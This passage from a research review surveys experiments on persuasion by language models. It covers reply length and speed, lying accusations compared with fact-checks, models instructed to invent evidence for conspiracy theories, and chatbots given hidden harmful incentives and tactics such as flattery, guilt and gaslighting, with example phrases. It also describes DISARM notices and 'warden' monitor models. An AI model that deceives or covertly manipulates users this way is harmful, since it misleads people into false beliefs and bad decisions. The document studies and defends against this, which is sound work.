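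In one condition of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues shortened GPT-4's replies without slowing them down. They told it to keep its arguments against a conspiracy theory "as short as possible while still being persuasive". This cut the text from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7.

The shorter replies worked at least as well. Belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version. After adjusting for initial belief, the estimated difference was 2.7 points in favour of the short replies, with a 95% credible interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies in this range.

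Removing the facts had a much larger effect. In the evidence-free version, belief fell by only 3.8 points. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims (such as a measured temperature or a detail of the Apollo flag), compared with about 13 in the other versions.

Shortening may have done so little harm partly because the model mostly cut friendly remarks and expressions of common ground, and kept nearly as much of the evidence. In another version, the model was instructed to inform people rather than persuade them. It was also much less chatty, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. Conversations with more factual rebuttals and credible sources tended to reduce belief more, while rapport and storytelling made no clear difference.

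Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to avoid evidence changed several things at once. Besides telling stories, the model used 91% of its opening messages to ask people to consider those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Some believers may have found this irritating or irrelevant. The experiment shows that an argument without facts is much weaker, but not exactly which feature of the factual argument makes it more persuasive.

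Hackenburg and colleagues found that models became less persuasive when they wrote less. The result for short replies may differ because GPT-4 still wrote more than their constrained models and kept more of its claims. It sent three messages in each conversation, so its "short" replies averaged 196 words, compared with 55 for the constrained models. It also lost only a third of its claims, compared with two thirds for the constrained models.

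The number of claims should therefore have made only a small difference in Costello and colleagues' experiment. If every doubling adds 2.6 points, cutting the number of claims from 26.2 to 17.7 would reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. The estimate went in the opposite direction, which is slight evidence against the idea that every extra claim helps, but the result can't rule out a small loss of persuasion from making fewer claims.

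The subject may also matter. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory has usually given specific reasons for it, and a few facts that address those reasons may be enough. Costello and colleagues suggest that finding the right counterevidence matters more than presenting many facts. In their second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. No single fact decides a policy question such as whether to ban smartphones, so a persuader may gain more there from covering many considerations.

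### Changing only the delay

None of these experiments isolates the effect of reply speed. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*. They randomly assigned 240 US adults to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each GPT-4o reply to begin while using it for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague. Once a reply began, it appeared at the same rate in every group.

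People who waited 2 seconds for replies rated them as less thoughtful (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the replies as slightly less useful than people who waited 9 seconds did, but with more than a dozen ratings to compare, this weak result could easily be due to chance. The wait had no significant effect on how much people trusted the information.

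About 31% of the participants who noticed a delay and commented on it took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits. In this experiment the software had held the text back, so a pause affects how people interpret a reply even when it has nothing to do with how the model produced it.

Tan and colleagues also asked participants how hurried or rushed the tasks felt, which is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring the complaint about speed. The answers did not differ significantly between the groups. But the participants were using the model as an assistant and had no argument to defend. A 2-second reply is also slow compared with those of Hackenburg and colleagues' unconstrained models.

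Other studies disagree about whether faster replies help or hurt. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), most participants said they would use the system with the fastest replies and rejected the slowest. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes earlier work by Efendić and colleagues in which people considered slow predictions from an algorithm less accurate and relied on them less. People expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so they don't see a delay as a sign of careful thought. They may be more willing to see it that way when an algorithm gives advice or makes an argument.

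*Explaining the Wait*, an online study of 194 people, calls the evidence on chatbot speed and trust inconclusive and suggests that people may need an explanation of a delay to interpret it. A participant who waits 92 seconds for two sentences might assume that her partner is thinking, typing slowly or doing something else. The higher human-likeness ratings suggest that many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants found the slow, brief messages more natural, but they don't show how participants explained the delay to themselves.

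Few studies directly test how reply delay affects persuasion, as opposed to trust or perceived thoughtfulness. Nova (2004), in *[Research] Physical distance and persuasion in virtual environment*, reproduces the abstract of a 1999 article by Moon, who ran two experiments on people communicating through or with a computer. In both, the relationship between delay and persuasion was nonmonotonic, meaning a longer delay made people easier to persuade over one range and harder to persuade over another. If the same is true of language models, comparing an instant reply with a 92-second one could miss the most persuasive delay.

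Moon's computers were far less capable than current models, so the result may not apply to them. Still, that result and Tan and colleagues' findings give little reason to think that an instant reply is persuasive in itself. Length is more likely than speed to explain most of the 4.2 points, because the number of claims and the ratings for argument strength and learning all fell by a large amount. If so, speed matters mainly because it lets a model write long replies without making people wait.

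## Accusations of lying compared with the accuracy of what was said

A model that makes half a dozen checkable claims in every reply has many chances to get something wrong. Three of de Wynter and Yuan's volunteers said the model was lying, but nobody has fact-checked their debates. Larger experiments have recorded both a persuader's accuracy and how strongly participants felt it had lied, so the two can be compared.

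### Ratings of lying and the fact-check

After each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much their partner had "lied or made things up". They also used automated web search to check the claims in every persuader's messages. Participants' ratings for lying were almost uncorrelated with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

A correlation of 1 would mean that the rating rose exactly in step with the share of inaccurate claims, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variation that the two measures share. Here that is 0.05² = 0.0025, so differences in accuracy account for about 0.25% of the variation in ratings of lying. Another way to see how little this is would be to pick two conversations at random and guess that the less accurate persuader got the higher rating. If both measures are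 normally distributed, the guess is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.05)}{\pi} \approx 51.6\%$$

which is barely better than tossing a coin.

Poor measurement could partly explain the weak correlation, because the fact-check makes mistakes and a single question is a crude way to find out whether someone felt deceived. But the noise would have to be extreme to hide a strong correlation. Even if half the variation in each measure were noise, the underlying correlation would be 0.05 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.10, or 1% of the variation. Participants did have differences in accuracy to detect, since some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. A few participants who knew the subject well could still have judged correctly without noticeably changing the correlation across everyone.

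The two measures also capture slightly different things. The models had instructions to persuade people with information, so many of their inaccurate claims may have been errors rather than lies. But the question also asked about making things up, which a model can do without intending to deceive, and people's answers still didn't follow the models' accuracy.

Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with persuasion. Across the 13 groups of conversations, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the number of all claims did (0.89), as one would expect if the false claims were persuading people too. Similarly, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the total number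 of claims was held constant. True and false claims weren't randomly assigned, so these analyses don't prove that a false claim works as well as a true one.

If accusations are unrelated to accuracy, the chance that any one of them is right depends only on how often the model is wrong. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra was rarely wrong. An automated check gave 95.7% of its 12,681 claims a score above 50 out of 100. About a quarter of the conversations (367 of 1,448) contained at least one claim that scored 50 or less, and over half of those claims scored exactly 50. A random accusation that this model had said something inaccurate would therefore be right about a quarter of the time, or less if claims scoring exactly 50 don't count as inaccurate. The most persuasive set-ups in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* made six or seven inaccurate claims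 per conversation, so the same accusation would nearly always be right. Which model someone talked to and what its instructions were are therefore a better guide to whether it said false things than whether the person felt lied to.

### Models that argue for a conspiracy theory

A stronger test is to have some models argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in four experiments with 3,996 US adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The model argued either for or against it. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false, so a model that promoted one was nearly always arguing for something untrue.

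The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the third, the instructions required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for the theory | Belief after arguing against it | False claims, for | False claims, against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
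| Safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model was allowed to invent evidence, it changed beliefs about as much by promoting a conspiracy theory as by debunking one, and the small differences were not statistically significant. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories nearly as readily as the version whose safeguards the researchers had removed.

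Participants rated the promoting model higher than the debunking model. In the first experiment, it scored 6.15 out of 10 for providing new information, against 5.14 (d = 0.37, where d is the difference in standard deviations). Its arguments scored 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 (d = 0.33). On a scale from −2 for adversarial to 2 for collaborative, it scored 0.83, against 0.41 (d = 0.42). Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after promotion and 0.37 after debunking. The difference between these increases is tiny (g = 0.09), and a difference of the same size in the second experiment was not quite statistically significant.

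None of these ratings measured whether participants thought the model was lying. The closest was a rating of how biased the model seemed, which was almost the same for both sides. In the second experiment, the promoting model made false claims roughly five times as often as the debunking model, but participants did not rate it as more biased.

The promoting model's better ratings don't mean that people prefer falsehoods. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, which the promoting model supported and the debunking model challenged. Costello and colleagues suggest this as a reason why the promoting model seemed more collaborative. They also report one pooled analysis of all four experiments in which the debunking model scored higher on a combined rating. They don't explain why this conflicts with the separate results for each experiment, and their discussion repeats that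 the promoting model was rated better, so the separate results are the safer guide.

**Corrections.** Everyone who talked to a promoting model then read a statement that the AI might have used false information. In a second conversation, another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second experiment, ending 3.2 points below. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. That participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence and fell to 10% after the correction.

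This is encouraging, because it shows that people will give up a false belief when they learn how they came by it. But the participants had not worked this out for themselves, and outside an experiment nobody would correct the model a minute later. Before giving their final rating, they also had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims, which left little doubt about the answer the researchers expected.

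Instructing the models to be accurate cut the promoting model's effect by roughly two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. In 14.8% of the conversations, the promoting model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model tried to promote the theory, but had about 64% of the standard model's effect.

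The model could raise belief in a theory without making many false claims. In the quarter of conversations where it promoted a theory most accurately, belief still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. The model was probably paltering (misleading people with true statements), so counting false claims would understate how often an accusation of deception was fair.

**Refusals.** The fourth experiment used four newer models with their normal safeguards and again gave them permission to invent evidence.

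| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

When asked to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 refused outright in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5%, so people who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. The other three models complied in at least 88% of conversations. With Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, more than four in five of the claims supporting the theory were false, and participants still came to believe it more. Gemini made the most false claims and had the smallest effect of the three, which might mean that people noticed, but the evidence is weak because there are only three models and they differ in many other ways.

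### An adviser that is always wrong

People in these experiments talked to the model once. Someone who uses the same chatbot repeatedly could learn from its mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often people switched to its answer. Some groups saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others got no feedback.

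The third experiment, which randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, gives the clearest comparison. On the last question, the model tried to talk each person out of the correct answer they had been most confident in, with confidence averaging 95%.

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% switched | 21% switched |
| Without feedback | 38% switched | 48% switched |

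People who got feedback learned to discount the model that kept being wrong. Without feedback, that model persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the model with a perfect record. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a bad record makes a model more persuasive. Both rates are high for people who started out right and nearly certain, since only about 3% of them would have been expected to switch by chance.

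The model was even more persuasive when people felt unsure about the last question. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people switched answers 90% of the time if the model had always been right before and 89% of the time if it had always been wrong. Its instructions limited each message to about 300 characters, so overwhelming people with claims can't be the only way to get them to accept false ones.

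Jones and colleagues also asked participants how often the adviser had been wrong, how likely it was to have made errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. The third question is closer to an accusation of lying than a general rating for making things up is, and in this study the accusation could be true because the researchers had authorised the model to lie.

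With feedback, people in the first experiment knew that the always-wrong model had often been wrong. They rated how often at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the always-right model. But they couldn't tell why, and rated honest error (5.7) about as likely as deliberate instructions to mislead them (5.9). In the second experiment, people without feedback thought the always-wrong model had been wrong more often than the always-right one, but no more often than the model that was right half the time. They were not significantly more likely to think that anyone had told it to mislead them. In the third experiment, people without feedback were more suspicious that the always-wrong model was arguing for wrong answers on purpose.

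This last result is the best evidence that a feeling of being deceived can track real deception. The link probably appeared here and not in Hackenburg and colleagues' data because one model was always right and the other always wrong, on questions where many people were sure of the answer. Policy arguments don't offer such a clear contrast. The suspicion did little good, since the group that felt it switched to the wrong answer 48% of the time.

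### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, some people talked to GPT-5 and others to another participant, without being told which. Everyone got feedback. People ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser and the person agreed from the start. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, before it had a track record, the model persuaded people 83% of the time and humans 50% of the time.

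On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. A good record made no clear difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% and 45% respectively. Jones and colleagues suggest that humans often didn't know enough to explain even a correct answer, so when they tried, they lost the credibility they had gained by being right.

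The transcripts support this. When arguing for a correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and GPT-5 did in about 5%. One human assured a participant that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. Yet participants' estimates of how often the adviser had said incorrect things did not differ significantly between humans and GPT-5. They seem to have judged the adviser by whether its final answer was right, which they learned from the feedback, and to have missed many of the errors in the reasons it gave.

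### The case that people can screen out bad arguments

All this is hard to reconcile with an optimistic view that Costello and colleagues described before testing it. It holds that people are not gullible and that strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones. It also holds that true positions have better evidence behind them, so the truth should have an advantage in any debate. Four results give this view some support.

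In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz that paid for correct answers, while a persuader steered them towards either the right answer or the wrong one. People chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet steered them towards 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. With human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

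People resisted most of Claude's attempts to mislead them, even when the stakes were real. They followed its truthful advice 88.6% of the time and its misleading advice 45.7% of the time, but that 43-point gap overstates how well they detected misleading advice. Someone who ignored the persuader and knew 70% of the answers would appear to follow truthful advice 70% of the time and misleading advice 30% of the time, a gap of 40 points. Claude also lowered people's accuracy when it argued for wrong answers, and it misled them more often than humans did. But its influence faded over the ten questions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people learning that it was unreliable.

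Very large changes of belief were also more often toward the truth. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, 16% of the people who heard a theory debunked moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard it promoted. The later experiments showed the same pattern. Promotion seems to have convinced many people that the theory might be true, while debunking led a smaller number to drop it altogether. One possible reason is that a decisive fact can end an argument, while invented evidence may rarely feel decisive. Part of the gap could also arise because belief started at 55 on average, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

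The difference between debunking and promotion was greater for what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. After debunking, the share who would publicly post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points with either model, and neither increase was quite significant. People seem to have been careful about what they would post publicly rather than good at spotting falsehoods, since the advantage for debunking was just as large among those whose private belief had not moved in the model's direction.

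The most direct evidence is from Jones and colleagues, who pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its track record did not indicate whether it was right. It persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. This truth advantage grew with people's confidence in their own answers, from about 1 percentage point at 50% confidence to about 17 at 90%. It came almost entirely from people who were already right, who became much harder to persuade as their confidence rose.

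The truth advantage also appeared only in full conversations. Some participants in the third experiment saw just a one-line message stating which answer was correct. On the first four questions, without feedback, they accepted 25% of the true messages that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones. In full conversations the figures were 81% and 48%. Having to defend a false answer exposes its weaknesses, and the model conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it argued for a right one. When the concessions were left out, the overall truth advantage narrowly missed statistical significance, but its link with confidence grew stronger.

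Human advisers had a larger truth advantage than GPT-5 on the last question. They succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. This difference was not significant, so it is too early to say that models are better at hiding a weak case. It would be plausible, though, because the human advisers did worst when they had to argue for an answer they thought was false.

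People reject some bad arguments, but mainly those that contradict something they already know. This protects them least when they ask about things they don't know, which is when most people consult a chatbot. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether an answer is right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence on these deliberately tricky questions were wrong. People who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no better than others at resisting wrong answers in those subjects.

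### What else might prompt an accusation

Inaccuracy explains little of the lying rating, and no study here has tested what explains the rest. The explanations below are guesses, some with indirect support.

Disagreement is the most plausible explanation for the accusations of lying. The debunking model made fewer false claims than the promoting one, but people found it more adversarial, and people who think someone is against them can easily come to think that person is dishonest. However, people can also tell honest opponents from dishonest ones, so rating a model as adversarial is not the same as accusing it of lying.

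A true claim can also sound false. One of Jones and colleagues' questions was whether 0.999, with the nines repeating forever, equals 1. It does, but the advisers persuaded more people when they argued that it doesn't. Someone who hears a surprising truth during an argument may well conclude that her opponent made it up. In the smartphone example, a participant who has watched her nephew's attention get worse might react this way to the statement that several kinds of screen use have no known link to attention, even if the statement is correct.

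Confidence might matter in a similar way. Liu and colleagues found that models expressed more conviction than human persuaders, and think this helped the models persuade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, models used fewer emphatic words than humans but also hedged less. An unhedged statement may sound authoritative to someone inclined to believe it and like a bluff to someone who isn't.

The only evidence on speed is that the two volunteers in de Wynter and Yuan's study who complained about it also alleged lying. People who receive claims faster than they can check them might reasonably suspect that someone doesn't want them to check. The two volunteers might equally have disliked the whole experience and complained about everything.

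An experiment could separate these explanations by having the model make the same true claims to every participant. Researchers would vary whether the model argued for or against the participant's view, whether it hedged, and whether it paused before replying, then count how many people said it had lied. Any accusation of making things up would be false, and differences between the groups would show what had prompted the accusations.

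## Noticing manipulation and pushing back

When someone complains that a model gaslit or bullied them in an open debate, it is hard to tell whether they are right, because nobody instructed the model to manipulate them. Other experiments remove most of this doubt by giving the model a hidden objective to pursue while appearing to give ordinary advice. Researchers then know the manipulation is real, and can measure how many people notice it and whether noticing helps.

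### How a manipulative adviser works

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 adults in the US and UK ask GPT-4o for advice about everyday matters such as money, careers and relationships. In some conversations, the model's instructions contained a harmful incentive, such as getting people to spend more, reveal personal data or rely on the chatbot instead of their friends. The model was told to make this look like the best choice and never reveal its agenda. In others, the hidden incentive was prosocial, such as pointing people towards cheaper options. In the rest, the model had no hidden incentive and gave balanced advice. In half of the versions, the model also had a profile of the person's background, values and personality.

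Before each reply, a model with a hidden incentive received three randomly chosen tactics and could use one of them or none. The full list has 17 tactics, including these:

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Flattery | "You're clearly someone who makes smart decisions" |
| Guilt | "Think about how disappointed your family would be if you made this choice" |
| Scarcity | "Not many people are doing this" |
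| Authority | "Leading researchers at Harvard have found that this approach is most effective" |
| Gaslighting | "Are you sure that's really what you want?" |

Labels like these are hard to apply to real conversations. A friend could ask "are you sure?" without wanting to undermine anyone, and citing researchers is manipulative only if the research doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Two trained annotators chose the same tactic for only 55% of 98 turns. Recognizing that a model is steering someone seems to be easier than identifying the tactic. The same annotators agreed much better on how strongly the model was pursuing a hidden incentive (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they rated only 17 whole conversations.

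### How far people moved and how many noticed

Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed a statement related to the incentive. The table shows how many points their ratings moved in the direction of the incentive.

| Hidden incentive | Without a personal profile | With a personal profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +9.7 | +10.4 |
| Prosocial | −2.8 | −0.4 |
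| None | +3.5 | −0.5 |

These averages come from the first version of the paper (March 2026) and don't appear in a later version. The later version does report that people in the harmful conditions were more likely to move towards the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). It also adds a smaller experiment in which 115 people talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their beliefs moved about as much as those of people who talked to GPT-4o, so the results probably don't depend on one model.

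Shen and colleagues point out that people may already have agreed with the prosocial statements, which would leave little room for their agreement to increase. The gap between harmful and prosocial incentives therefore doesn't show that bad advice is inherently more persuasive.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured choices instead of beliefs. The 233 participants were given hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. For example, someone choosing a fitness tracker could pick one that suited the budget, one that was too expensive, one with a costly subscription, or one that might not exist. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a GPT-4o agent for at least ten turns.

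One version of the agent tried to help the user. Another had the hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological strategies.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
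| Found the agent helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the agent helpful (emotional problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned a hidden motive (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned a hidden motive (emotional problems) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3% for the agent with the hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral agent. Those figures would reduce the gap from about 33 points to about 27, which is still large.

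Most people found the manipulative agents helpful, and few mentioned a hidden motive. But nobody asked them about motives, and some may have had suspicions they didn't write down, so the last two rows are minimum figures. Suspicion was more common for purchases, perhaps because people expect an agenda from a salesperson but not from someone consoling them.

The psychological strategies did not make the agent more effective at changing people's choices. They may have made the manipulation easier to notice, since more people mentioned a motive when the agent used them to influence purchases (28.9% versus 13.2%). This evidence is weak, because those percentages would be eleven and five people out of 38.

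In a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, UK and India. They gave the model a covert goal, telling it in one condition to use specific manipulative cues and in another not to deceive anyone. They also found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successful it was. Someone who watches for flattery and appeals to guilt could therefore fail to notice when a model influences them through its choice of facts.

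### Naming the tactic during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people resist manipulation better when the chat window points it out as it happens. The researchers first interviewed 12 people who had just talked to a manipulative agent through a prototype of the DISARM interface. The agent was often so overt that people recognised its intent without help and saw little reason to open the explanations. Subtler pressure was harder to describe. One person sensed that the agent was pushing, "but I didn't know how", and said the labels made this more apparent. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and all had or were studying for a degree, so they may have been unusually good at spotting manipulation.

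Smith and colleagues made the agent subtler for the main experiment. They also removed a panel that listed every tactic so far, because interviewees found it overwhelming and rarely used it. The final interface worked as follows, for example for someone who had asked about managing her money while the agent nudged her towards risky decisions:

1. After the agent's third reply, a notice interrupted the chat. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and said whether the latest pressure was emotional, cognitive or social.
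2. From then on, a small tag appeared under every reply that used a tactic.
3. If she clicked on a reply, the interface highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might be affecting her and named the hidden incentive it might serve.
4. A summary, which she could open at any time, showed what share of the replies had used a tactic and which incentives they had advanced.

The interface displayed the tactic and incentive that the agent had chosen before writing each reply, so it didn't have to detect either one. Smith and colleagues had also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), and a language model's labels matched theirs barely better than chance (0.01 to 0.11). A real product would have no access to a manipulative chatbot's plans, so its notices would be wrong much more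 often.

In the main experiment, 488 US adults talked to the agent, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, for seven to ten messages. The 250 people without notices moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting. The 238 with notices moved an average of 3.3 points, or 78% less. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

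The percentage is less certain than the difference in points. The program offered each person topics on which they had reported low belief and confidence. Unusually low answers tend to rise when people answer again, even if nothing has persuaded them, and the experiment had no neutral chat to measure this effect. If it accounted for 3 points of the rise in both groups, the notices would have removed almost all of the agent's real influence, reducing it from 12.3 points to 0.3.

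The notices may also have helped less than they seemed to. People who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may report a smaller change to avoid looking gullible. The notices also revealed the agent's incentive and why it could be harmful, so participants could tell what the researchers thought of the belief. They could have lowered their ratings for that reason without learning to recognise flattery. Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so it isn't clear whether naming the tactic or revealing the incentive had more effect.

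The notices also changed people's opinion of the agent. Participants rated it on seven-point scales before the researchers told everyone about the hidden incentive.

| Rating | Without notices | With notices |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| The agent was ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| The agent was sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| The agent was reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| The agent was capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
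| The advice was biased | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| The advice was helpful | 4.74 | 3.70 |
| I plan to act on some of the advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

People who saw no notice rated the advice slightly above the midpoint for bias, but still tended to think the agent meant well. They may have noticed that the advice favoured one side without suspecting that the agent was working against them. Notices lowered ratings of the agent's ethics and intentions more than ratings of its ability, which makes sense because an agent can be both manipulative and capable.

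Learning about the hidden incentive afterwards had a weaker effect than the notices. When Smith and colleagues revealed the incentive at the end, average willingness to act on the advice fell only to 3.63 in the group without notices. The group with notices was already below 3.63 before the reveal, and fell further to 2.81. A warning may work better while people are still forming an opinion, though some participants may also have wanted their second answers to look consistent with their first.

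### What people wrote back

Smith and colleagues sorted all 1,927 messages from the group with notices into 16 kinds of response, in five categories. A message could have more than one label.

| What the person did | Share of messages | Kinds of response |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on without resisting | 40.5% | Cooperative replies (38.8%), very short replies (10.1%) |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | Questioning the logic (12.7%), saying the advice didn't suit their situation or values (12.0%), giving a counterexample (3.9%), asking for proof (1.1%) |
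| Tried to redirect the agent | 24.0% | Asking for specifics (11.8%), refusing a suggestion (6.6%), asking for another perspective (5.5%), vetoing a framing (1.0%) |
| Expressed a feeling | 7.0% | Disbelief (5.4%), discomfort (1.0%), hostility (0.7%) |
| Challenged the agent's motives | 4.6% | Naming a pattern of bias (3.2%), asking whether it was manipulating them (1.1%), ordering it to stop manipulating (0.4%) |

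Direct confrontation was rare. In 22 messages people asked something like "are you trying to manipulate me", and in eight they told the agent to stop ("I need objective advice, not flattery"). In another 19 they rejected a line of argument without mentioning manipulation ("could you stop pushing the paid apps"). In 61 messages people described a pattern in the agent's behavior ("it feels like you are steering me to only that option"). People may have seen little point in asking whether the agent was manipulative when the interface had already displayed that information.

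A typical cooperative reply was "Ok thank you, that could be helpful". The share of such replies probably overstates how passive people were after a warning, because Smith and colleagues apparently included messages from before the first warning, which could be up to three of the roughly eight each person sent. But some messages they counted as redirecting may not have been resistance. Someone who asks "Can you name like specific stocks or etfs" could be testing a vague adviser or preparing to follow its advice.

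Only the group with notices was coded, so we can't tell whether the notices made people push back more. The experiment does show that people can be much harder to influence even when many of their replies are cooperative. Participants may have given the advice less weight without saying so. This differs from Tomaino's account of debates with a supposed AI, in which people who argue back less are easier to persuade.

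People who carried on more often moved further towards the agent's goal, but the correlation was modest (r = 0.28). Expressing feelings (−0.22) and arguing with the content (−0.13) correlated with smaller shifts. Challenging the agent's motives was not reliably correlated with movement in either direction (−0.08).

This doesn't prove that pushing back protects people, since those who were already harder to persuade may have objected more. The agent also had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so objecting may have reduced the pressure in this experiment. A commercial chatbot with a sales target might try another tactic instead.

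### A second model that advises the user

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning system that has to detect manipulation on its own. A second model, the warden, reads the conversation but can't see the first model's instructions or private reasoning. After each message from the first model, the warden either sends the user private advice or does nothing. It can't block or change anything, and the user can ignore its advice.

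They had 120 people make four decisions in conversation with an AI:

- which of two candidates to hire
- how much access to give a coding assistant to their files
- whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board
- which of three simulated funds to invest in

For each participant, the AI had a hidden goal in two decisions and gave honest help in the other two. The study included honest help partly so that participants wouldn't start to assume that every AI was manipulative.

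People made the decision the manipulative model was pushing for 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access, 38 for the board strategy and 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant. Not all of the remaining 30.4% were successfully manipulated, because some people would have chosen the weaker candidate or the worse fund without any pressure.

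The manipulative model was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is encouraging because it suggests that an older or cheaper model can protect people from a newer one. Smith and colleagues failed to build a detector, but their task was different. DISARM had to identify which of 17 tactics a model was using, whereas a warden only has to detect that the model is pushing one option. The warden also gives practical advice, such as how to respond, which DISARM did not.

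The two experiments can't show which approach works better, because they measured different outcomes and used different models and topics. DISARM reduced a shift in belief by 78%, and the warden reduced a rate of bad decisions by about 54%. The experiments also don't show whether people need the details. Wachowiak and colleagues acknowledge that a warden's presence, or an alert with any content, might have had some of the same effect. When they replaced the human users with language models, the content of the advice did seem to matter, but simulated users often made different decisions from real ones.

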